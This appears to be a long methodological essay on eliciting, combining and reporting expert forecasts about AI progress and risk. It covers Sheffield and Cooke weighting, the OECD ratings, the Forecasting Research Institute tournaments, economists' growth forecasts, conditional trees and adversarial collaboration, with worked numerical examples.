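An estimate consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the first two. Experts choose their own confidence levels, so organisers usually stretch the ranges to a common level before combining them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40%, and she is 60% confident that the truth lies between 30% and 60%. To get a 90% range, the organiser multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 25% to 70%. This assumes that the width of her range is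 proportional to her confidence level, which is a convenient approximation.

Asking for four numbers for each estimate adds to an already heavy workload. The ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) requires 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, from each expert in every round.

Murray and colleagues used IDEA in their workshop on AI and malware. They kept each group small because larger groups tend not to use everyone's opinion, and they put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. They cite 2016 research by Hanea and colleagues in which discussion made answers more accurate. Their workshop couldn't test this because nobody knows the true chance that an imaginary gang will succeed. However, the gap between its two groups suggests that the result may depend on who takes part.

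### The Sheffield framework

In the Sheffield framework, the group tries to agree on a single answer. The organisers assemble the evidence in a dossier, which each expert reads before privately writing down a quantile forecast. The facilitator then displays all the forecasts, asks the experts who are furthest apart to explain their forecasts, and leads a discussion.

The experts have to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after reading the dossier and listening to the discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. The expert who said 60% may still think 60% is right, but accept that an observer who had heard the other three would say 25%. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed values and explains what it implies, such as a one-in-ten chance of a result above a certain level. If the experts find this implausible, they adjust the values. The process ends when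 they accept the curve.

This method can account for the quality of an argument, which an average of the four numbers cannot. If the 60% came from someone who had seen a relevant test result, the observer should move a long way towards it. If it came from a misreading of the question, the observer should ignore it. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to involve everyone, keep personal opinions out of the discussion and avoid ending it too early.

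There is little evidence about how accurate the agreed answers are. A good test would need several groups to answer the same questions, and the outcomes would have to become known later. Each group also takes a lot of expert time. Nearly all the tests with real experts and real problems come from practitioners of Cooke's method, which combines experts' answers with a formula.

### Learning from others or giving in to them

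When experts' estimates converge, the experts may have learned something from one another or may just dislike standing out, and the final numbers can look the same either way.

Suppose the four experts see a median of 15% and each moves halfway towards it only to fit in. Their estimates become 8.5%, 12.5%, 17.5% and 37.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest falls from 58 points to 29, so the organisers could report that agreement had doubled, even though the median is still 15% and nobody has learned anything new about AI.

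Experts who share evidence can have good reason to settle on a higher probability than any of them gave before. For example, two experts might both start at 50%. Each then finds an independent clue that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, and so raises her estimate to 75%. If they tell each other about their clues, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and both should say 90%. Averaging their 75% estimates would still give 75%, because an average can't be higher than the highest estimate.

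Movement beyond the original range of estimates suggests that people may have exchanged real information, but discussion can also push a group to an extreme when its members already lean the same way. Moving towards the middle without hearing a new argument can be reasonable too. If three competent colleagues disagree with you, that is some evidence that you have missed something, though it is weaker evidence if all three read the same article.

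Delphi's anonymity reduces the pressure to defer to prominent people, but a summary of the group's numbers still shows everyone where the majority is. An organiser could measure the summary's influence by using questions with known answers and giving half the panel only the numbers and the other half only the reasons. If the half given numbers converged as much as the other half but became no more accurate, conformity would be the more likely explanation for its convergence.

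### The OECD's ratings of AI

The OECD's project tested discussion under favourable conditions, because its questions were mostly about what AI could already do. In the 2016 pilot, computer scientists met for two days to discuss whether AI could answer 113 questions from the survey of adult skills. They rated each question yes, no or maybe, assuming that a development team had a year and $1 million to prepare a system. Later studies used a modified Delphi method, with an online survey followed by a three-hour meeting. The pilot and its follow-up relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts.

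The project also tried to recruit a larger panel to rate science questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, and ran a small randomised test of incentives as it did so. It contacted 170 experienced experts and divided the 44 who replied into four groups of 11, which were offered €800, co-authorship of a report, both, or nothing. More than half of the €800 group (at least six people) completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five (at most two) of those offered only co-authorship. Only 18 of the 170 experts finished. Baret and colleagues concluded that regular surveys on this scale would be very difficult, though smaller groups seemed to give similar overall results.

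The team measured agreement by checking whether more than half, or more than two-thirds, of the experts had given the same rating. It also measured how widely the ratings spread around the average. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was generally low. Agreement increased between the 2016 pilot and the later assessments on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions.

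The discussion showed that much of the disagreement about numeracy came from how the experts interpreted the questions. Some had judged whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others had treated them as samples of a broad mathematical ability, which is a much harder standard. Their written reasons and comments in the meeting showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. They also knew different parts of the field, so a specialist in language might not have heard of a recent advance in computer vision until a colleague sent a reference.

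In response, the team clarified the instructions by giving experts examples of the questions and a description of the skills the questions tested. It also dropped the $1 million limit, which some had considered unrealistic. Experts understood the task better, but their ratings still varied considerably.

After the meetings, the team invited experts to revise their survey ratings. None did, although several had explained in the meeting how they would change them. The evidence for consensus therefore comes mainly from what experts said in front of their colleagues, where conformity is hardest to rule out. A short private vote at the end of each meeting would have given more convincing evidence.

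The project later moved towards using benchmark results directly, since the experts were already relying on them, and asked experts to interpret them. The OECD (2025) published a trial version of the resulting indicators, with ratings it had finalised in November 2024. It planned to update the indicators in early 2026, according to its *From PISA to AI*.

### A tournament of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much harder test of discussion. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest were mostly specialists in these risks.

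*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and experts first forecast alone. They then joined separate online teams for each group and could revise their forecasts after discussing them. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. The tournament covered 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

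Participants had financial reasons to argue well. The institute offered prizes for good written explanations and used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of the others' answers, so they could disagree with the group without losing money. But the score gave little direct reward for improving their own forecasts.

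The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The rows for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the rows for AI come from an account by Rose Hadshar and the institute. People often confuse the two sets of figures. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the AI questions, extinction includes any population below 5,000.

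| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of argument, the experts' median for extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. The teams had debated whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could plausibly kill everyone. In a survey after the tournament, the two groups still disagreed when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts.

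Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions so distant that they would never be confronted with the answer. The researchers note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and that these people overestimated how worried the others were. Both patterns fit this explanation, but the first would also appear if these people sincerely thought the danger would come later.

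Some participants gave more practical explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. By the time the experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months and were tired. They discussed the questions in written threads with teammates who were mostly anonymous, and a reply could take over a week. One participant had wanted to arrange calls instead. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so many of the experts whom the superforecasters needed to persuade or learn from may have left.

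The tournament is good evidence that time, money and a chance to argue don't reliably produce agreement about distant risks. It is weaker evidence of what a well-run conversation could do, because participants typed messages about 2100, while the OECD's experts talked live about present systems and could settle a point with a single reference. Since the two projects differed in both format and subject, we can't tell how much each affected the level of agreement.

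### Three kinds of average

When experts still disagree, the organisers can combine their answers arithmetically. The mean of 2%, 10%, 20% and 60% is 23%. The median, halfway between the two middle estimates, is 15%.

The geometric mean of odds takes an extra step. The organiser converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* experts, and converts the result back into a probability. The four estimates have odds of 0.0204, 0.1111, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is 0.00085, and its fourth root is 0.171. The combined probability is

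0.171 / (1 + 0.171) = 0.146, or 14.6%.

The three methods react differently to an extreme answer, as the table shows.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 23% | 15% | 14.6% |
| 2%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 30.5% | 15% | 21.1% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 22.5% | 15% | 5.1% |

One high estimate can easily pull up the mean, but the mean barely changes if the lowest estimate is 0.02% instead of 2%. The geometric mean of odds changes much more, because the odds differ by a factor of about a hundred. With this method, if one expert says exactly 0%, the combined answer is 0% whatever the others think, so an organiser has to set a minimum or use another method. The median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it limits the effect of typing errors but can also miss the insight of one expert who may know something the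 others don't.

Each method has a mathematical argument in its favour. The mean is right if exactly one of the four experts is right and each is equally likely to be that expert. The mean also keeps answers about different periods consistent. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60% that an event will happen by 2030, and 50%, 10% and 20% that it will happen in the following decade. Both medians are 20%, which suggests a 40% chance by 2040. But the experts' totals for 2040 are 60%, 30% and 80%, with a median of 60%. The means for the two periods always add up to the mean of the totals.

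The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the organiser combines the experts' answers before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose all four of the original experts learn of a result that doubles the odds. The geometric mean gives 25.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 32.6% if each expert updates before the organiser combines the answers, and 37.4% if the organiser combines them first and then doubles the odds.

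These arguments conflict, and no theory settles which property matters most. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and found no agreement on a best method. More elaborate schemes have generally improved only slightly on simple averages. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's on the questions that have since resolved. An organiser should choose the formula before seeing the answers, since in this case the choice alone moves the headline figure from 14.6% to 23%.

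### Cooke's performance weights

All three averages count every expert equally. Cooke's method instead weights experts by their results on a test, usually of about ten "seed questions" whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. The experts give quantile forecasts for both the seed questions and the study's main questions.

In a common version, experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile values, which divide the possible outcomes into four ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in each outer range and 45% in each inner one. The table shows results for two invented experts on ten seed questions.

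| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

To measure how far an expert's results are from the expected pattern, the organiser calculates

2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges,

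where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell in a range, and *p* is the share that should have. An empty range adds nothing. This gives 1.5 for Expert A and 15.0 for Expert B. A standard statistical table (chi-square, with three degrees of freedom) converts these figures into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is 0.68 for A and about 0.002 for B, and these are their accuracy scores. B's ranges were too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside what should have been 90% ranges.

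An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke therefore multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. Doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the ranges (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). Suppose B's information score is twice A's. A's combined score is still nearly 200 times as high because A's accuracy score is so much higher, and B gets only about 0.5% of the total weight.

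The organisers also set a minimum accuracy score, and experts who score below it get no weight. With this minimum, the weights work as a proper scoring rule in the long run, so experts who want influence do best by reporting what they believe. Organisers often choose the minimum that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This usually leaves only one or two experts with weight, though they still report the other experts' reasons.

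If the test gave the four experts weights of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the combined estimate would be

0.1 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 17.2%.

If only the second expert passed the minimum, it would be 10%.

### Does weighting work?

Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 58 studies, with 615 experts and 693 seed questions in total. The performance-weighted forecasts had higher accuracy scores in 45 studies and higher combined scores in 53. But these comparisons used the same questions that had determined the weights, which favours performance weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of an earlier set of 45 experiments, and adds that Cooke judged the results by the same formula he had used to choose the weights.

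A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and check them on the rest. Cooke reports that performance weights did better here too, by far more than chance would explain. He and his colleagues also shuffled the answers among the experts in each study a thousand times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In most studies they didn't, though Cooke estimates that luck could explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

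This is fairly strong evidence that some experts are reliably better than others at stating their uncertainty, but weaker evidence that a short test can rank them precisely. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences, but replies that most panels contain them.

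Keeping only one or two experts is harder to defend. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 related seed questions. When the organisers kept only the experts who met whichever minimum score looked best on the seed questions, the combined forecasts did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. When they kept everyone and used the scores only as weights, the errors were 13% to 19% smaller than with equal weights. Simulated experts are simpler than real ones, but the result suggests using the test to reduce an expert's influence rather than to exclude anyone.

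Methods simpler than formal testing have done poorly at identifying the best experts. In a few studies, experts rated one another, and those whom their colleagues ranked highest tended to perform worse. Weights based on citations did about as well as equal weights. Formal testing also has a drawback, since eminent people may resent it and refuse to take part.

### Why AI is hard to test experts on

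Seed questions have to come from the field the experts are being asked about. In an early experiment, experienced teachers at a technical college did much better than their students on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge. Testing people on the populations of cities would therefore do little to identify who understands AI.

For AI, the organisers want to test experts' judgement about the next ten years of progress, but the known answers they can test against are mostly published benchmark scores. A specialist may already know these scores, and anyone else can look them up. Companies hold many unpublished results but rarely share them, and their own staff would have an unfair advantage on questions about them.

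AI questions are also closely related to one another. A single strong model can raise the scores on mathematics, coding and science tests in the same week, so an expert who expected slow progress gets all three wrong at once. If the errors on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a standard approximation puts the effective number of independent questions at

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8.

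An expert's score would then depend largely on whether one general hunch about the pace of progress happened to be right that year.

Organisers could ask experts to predict measurements that an evaluator such as METR has made but not yet published. Experts could not look up the answers online, and organisers would have them within weeks. This would still test only short-range judgement, which may be a different skill from long-range judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on the tournament's early questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so weighting them by that accuracy would have done little to settle their disagreement about 2100.

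## Recording the disagreement that remains

When neither discussion nor a formula brings experts to agreement, the organisers still have to report how far apart the experts are, and why. A single combined figure can't show this. LEAP asked what share of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median expert said 25%, but a quarter of the experts said 10% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more.

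The same median could have come from a panel in which everyone was confident of about 25%, or one in which everyone thought anything from 5% to 60% was possible. A health ministry would want to know which kind of panel it had consulted. If every expert is unsure, better evidence about drug discovery might help them all. If the experts are instead confident but far apart, at least some of them are wrong, and it is worth finding out what they disagree about.

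### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Within-expert uncertainty is how wide each expert's range is, and between-expert disagreement is how far apart their central estimates are. To measure both, organisers first build a pooled distribution by averaging all the experts' probability distributions. This is the distribution of outcomes you would get by picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's forecast.

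Its spread follows a rule called the law of total variance. The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If every expert counts equally,

pooled variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

Suppose three experts forecast the percentage of working hours that AI will assist in some future year. The average of their means is 30.

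| Expert | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared distance of mean from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 25 | 400 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 400 | 900 |
| Average | 30 | – | 175 | 467 |

The pooled variance is 175 + 467 = 642, so disagreement accounts for 467/642, or 73%, and the experts' own uncertainty for the other 27%. These shares can depend heavily on one person. Without Expert C, the average variance is 62.5 and the variance of the means is 25, so disagreement accounts for only 29%.

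Across all the LEAP questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. The split varied by question and date. For working hours assisted by generative AI, uncertainty made up 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs, uncertainty's share rose from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

These percentages look more exact than they are. LEAP's experts gave only their 25%, 50% and 75% values, so the team had to fit a curve to each person's answers and make an assumption about how likely extreme values were, which heavily affects the variance. Adamczewski found that the AI Impacts surveys needed similar judgement calls, both in fitting the curves and in combining them.

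Murphy and colleagues therefore also report ranges that don't need a fitted curve. For working hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, which shows disagreement. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentile estimates were 9% and 28%, which roughly indicates individual uncertainty. The two ranges are about equally wide, which fits the nearly even split from the fitted curves.

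A pooled distribution can also be poorly calibrated even if every expert in it is well calibrated. In the earlier example, two experts each found an independent clue and moved from 50% to 75%. Each is well calibrated if the events they put at 75% happen 75% of the time. But when both have found a clue, the event happens 90% of the time, and their average is still 75%. The average is too cautious because it doesn't account for the experts knowing different things.

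A pooled distribution is therefore a good description of what a panel believes, but organisers may need another method for their best forecast. In the 2026 study of economists, Karger and colleagues used the pooled distribution to study disagreement. For their main results, they took the medians of the experts' 10%, 50% and 90% values separately. For American economic growth up to 2030, this gave an 80% range of 1.0% to 4.0%, compared with 0.7% to 4.6% for the economists' pooled distribution.

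Some researchers doubt that one probability distribution can express what an expert doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die. You know that one face has a star and two are blank, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET would report both numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility. This would distinguish an expert who has good reason to say 40% from one who has no idea and picks a number near the middle. But such answers would be harder to score, and the variance formula above wouldn't apply to them.

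### Locating a disagreement with conditional forecasts

When experts disagree, organisers can ask them for forecasts that assume some event has happened. If two experts' estimates converge under that assumption, much of their disagreement was probably about that event or something closely connected with it.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in their 2025 pilot survey. The main question was whether progress in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computing power, would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029.

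| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

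That conclusion holds only if AI succeeds. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster hold exactly these median views, and both think there is a 30% chance that AI will beat humans at month-long projects. The expert's overall estimate of 20% must then be the weighted average of her estimate if AI succeeds (20.5%, with a weight of 0.3) and her estimate if it fails (with a weight of 0.7), so the second estimate is 19.8%. The superforecaster's estimate if AI fails is 3.7%, which leaves the two 16 points apart, further than when they started. To learn whether a question would settle a dispute, organisers have to ask for estimates under both answers.

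Two other assumptions did less to bring the groups together. Both groups said they would learn little from AI scoring above human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. The other assumption was that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

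The groups disagreed even more about what would follow from an acceleration. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained.

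The participants' written reasons suggest that they were imagining different scenarios. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because of physical limits and because people would intervene. A follow-up survey could separate these disagreements by asking everyone to assume both the acceleration and AGI.

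The pilot had 18 participants, and some of their answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could change a median considerably. The pilot is therefore better evidence of where to look for disagreement than of how large the disagreement is.

### Pace or effects: the 2026 economists' study

Two economists who disagree about growth in 2050 may have different views of how fast AI will improve, or of what capable AI would do to an economy. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate these two sources of disagreement. Participants gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with rapid progress meaning that AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. They then forecast economic outcomes, both overall and under each scenario.

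On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and 14% to rapid progress alone, but their median forecasts stayed fairly close to recent trends. The table compares their forecasts with those of the AI experts, who came from industry and policy. Growth is an annual average over five years.

| Median forecast for 2050 | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
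|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Many also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles, according to the summary by Karger and colleagues.

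The team illustrates its method with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%. If B adopted A's view of the pace of AI but kept her own growth figures, her forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap. If she adopted A's growth figures but kept her 10% probability, her forecast would fall to 2.6% and the gap would widen slightly. A and B therefore disagree mainly about the pace of AI.

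The full method applies the law of total variance twice, to scenarios and to forecasters. This divides the variation into the forecasters' own uncertainty, their disagreement about how likely each scenario is, and their disagreement about what would happen within a scenario. With the standard deviations the team assigned to A and B, disagreement about pace makes up 11% of the variation, disagreement about effects makes up 3%, and the forecasters' own uncertainty makes up the rest.

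The real economists showed the opposite pattern.

| Economists' forecasts | Disagreement about pace | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 0.3% | 16% | 84% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 0.3% | 19% | 80% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 0.2% | 40% | 60% |
| Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 | 0.1% | 19% | 81% |

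Karger and colleagues concluded that economists differ mainly over the effects of highly capable AI. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute was about AI progress and that people largely agreed on the economics.

The economists disagreed about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because most expected even rapid progress to have limited effects. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to the overall forecast. For A, who expects rapid progress to add six points, the same change adds 0.8 points. A panel with more people who expect explosive growth could therefore produce a different result.

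The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about AI itself. Each combined mental work with robotics, so two economists who both assumed "rapid progress" could picture different AI, one barely meeting the description and the other far exceeding it. The calculation would count any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, since people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, by assuming faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

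Merging the slow and moderate scenarios may also distort the result. The team had to merge them because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 10% chance, but one gives slow progress 20% and the other 60%. Using the median growth forecasts for 2030, which were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, their forecasts for the merged scenario would be about 2.5% and 2.2%. The method would count this difference as disagreement about effects, even though the economists disagree only about pace. A gap of this size explains only a small part of the disagreement in the table, so it probably doesn't overturn the result.

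LEAP provides some independent support. In February 2026 it gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original study. The two groups' economic forecasts were still similar. For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, the medians were 3.0% in LEAP and 3.3% in the study.

People who agree about the future may still disagree about what to do. Economists and the general public gave similar forecasts for growth and employment, but 57% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Better forecasts would do little to settle such disputes, so organisers should report policy preferences separately from predictions.

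### Conditional trees

In the pilot and the economists' study, the organisers chose the conditions and could easily have missed the events that matter most to the experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts propose the events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each.

Each interview began with the participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event by 2030 that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this estimate. The participant suggested several, chose one, described it in more detail and gave a new estimate assuming it had occurred. They repeated this for 2050 and 2070, each time assuming the earlier events had happened. This produced a branching diagram, or tree, that traced one path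 towards greater danger. Some participants expected AI to advance too quickly for these dates to be useful, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own.

The participants' suggestions were often vague, and the team did not spend interview time on exact wording. Its question writers later turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions with resolution criteria. For example, one expert's concern about AI taking over administrative power became a question with several measurable triggers, including AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

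The team ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change her estimate. There are several ways to calculate it, and a simple one uses squared changes. Suppose an expert gives extinction a 10% chance. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and that she would then say 30%, or 5% if it did not appear. The expected squared change is

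0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010.

If she could learn for certain whether extinction would happen, the figure would be 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, so the warning sign provides about 11% of the most she could learn. An event that would raise her estimate to 90%, but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, provides less than 1%.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. The team compared 13 of the interview questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and 9 of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

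This comparison favours the interviews, because people on forecasting websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The ratings also come from only eight people, who had to make difficult conditional forecasts, some of them in under a minute. But the results are a good reason for organisers not to assume that the most popular questions are the most useful.

Even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. It asked about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively, and it provided 6.3% of the maximum information. The best of the popular questions provided 0.28%.

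The interviews also gave some evidence that the two groups look for different warning signs. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about AI's abilities and whether developers had given it the goals they intended. A test result that worries experts may therefore not worry superforecasters.

A crux is a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing people's estimates closer together, and not every informative question is one. Suppose a worried expert gives extinction a 20% chance, a sceptic gives it 1%, and some event would lead both to double their estimates. Both would learn a lot, but their estimates would become 40% and 2%, and the gap would grow from 19 points to 38. An event that moved the sceptic to 15% and the worried expert to 22% would be a much better crux. Organisers can find a crux only by asking both people about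 the same events.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to design a test that could settle the matter. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as a way for opposing scientists to resolve disputes that would otherwise continue. Working with an opponent makes it harder to choose a test that favors one side or to attack a weak version of the other side's argument.

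The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament failed to persuade either experts or superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project the institute ran afterwards, in April and May 2023, in which 22 people looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their beliefs about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put that risk at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

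Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The cruxes they found were small. The institute expected one of the best to narrow the gap by about 5%, or one percentage point out of 20. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, therefore presents the project as an exploration of the method's limits.

The journalist Dylan Matthews inferred that the disagreement doesn't come from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, since the project had supplied plenty of both. That seems right for anything people can learn by reading and talking. But evidence may still matter, because the evidence most important to these participants may not exist until well after 2030.

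The two sides were also closer than their headline figures suggest. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of severe harms that included major falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect disagreement about how soon AI could become dangerous. The wider definition of harm must also explain some of the convergence, but the institute would have to vary the period and the definition separately to know how much.

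Persuasion may be the wrong standard for judging this method. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Scholars can often run an experiment together and see the result within months, but people who disagree about AI in 2100 may have to wait decades for the result of a test they agree on.

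### How summaries lose dissent

Organisers may record a disagreement carefully in a long report but omit most of it from the summary that people read. LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would match a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, which measures how accurately AI systems forecast. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's February 2026 blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

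Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It pointed out that many who gave early dates had also argued that the achievement would mean little. The benchmark came from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depended on statistical adjustments. Many questions were about weather, sport and finance, where AI benefits from easy access to data. The organisers also tested several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

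Repeated rounds can make a lucky pass much more likely. If a system slightly below the benchmark has a 5% chance of beating it by luck in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in 26 rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. A superforecaster could therefore expect an early pass without expecting AI to be the better forecaster.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but it quoted the institute's own full report to support its case. In its blog post, the institute called the significance of the achievement "debated", and it explained why in the full report. It did not mention in the post that some of the doubters were the same people it called bullish. Not all superforecasters dismissed the benchmark, and one described beating it as a much higher bar than merely being competitive.

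A forecast of when AI will pass a benchmark is separate from an opinion about what passing would mean, and a summary should report both. This adds only a few words, as in "Superforecasters expect AI to pass this benchmark by 2028, but many doubt that passing would show better judgement."

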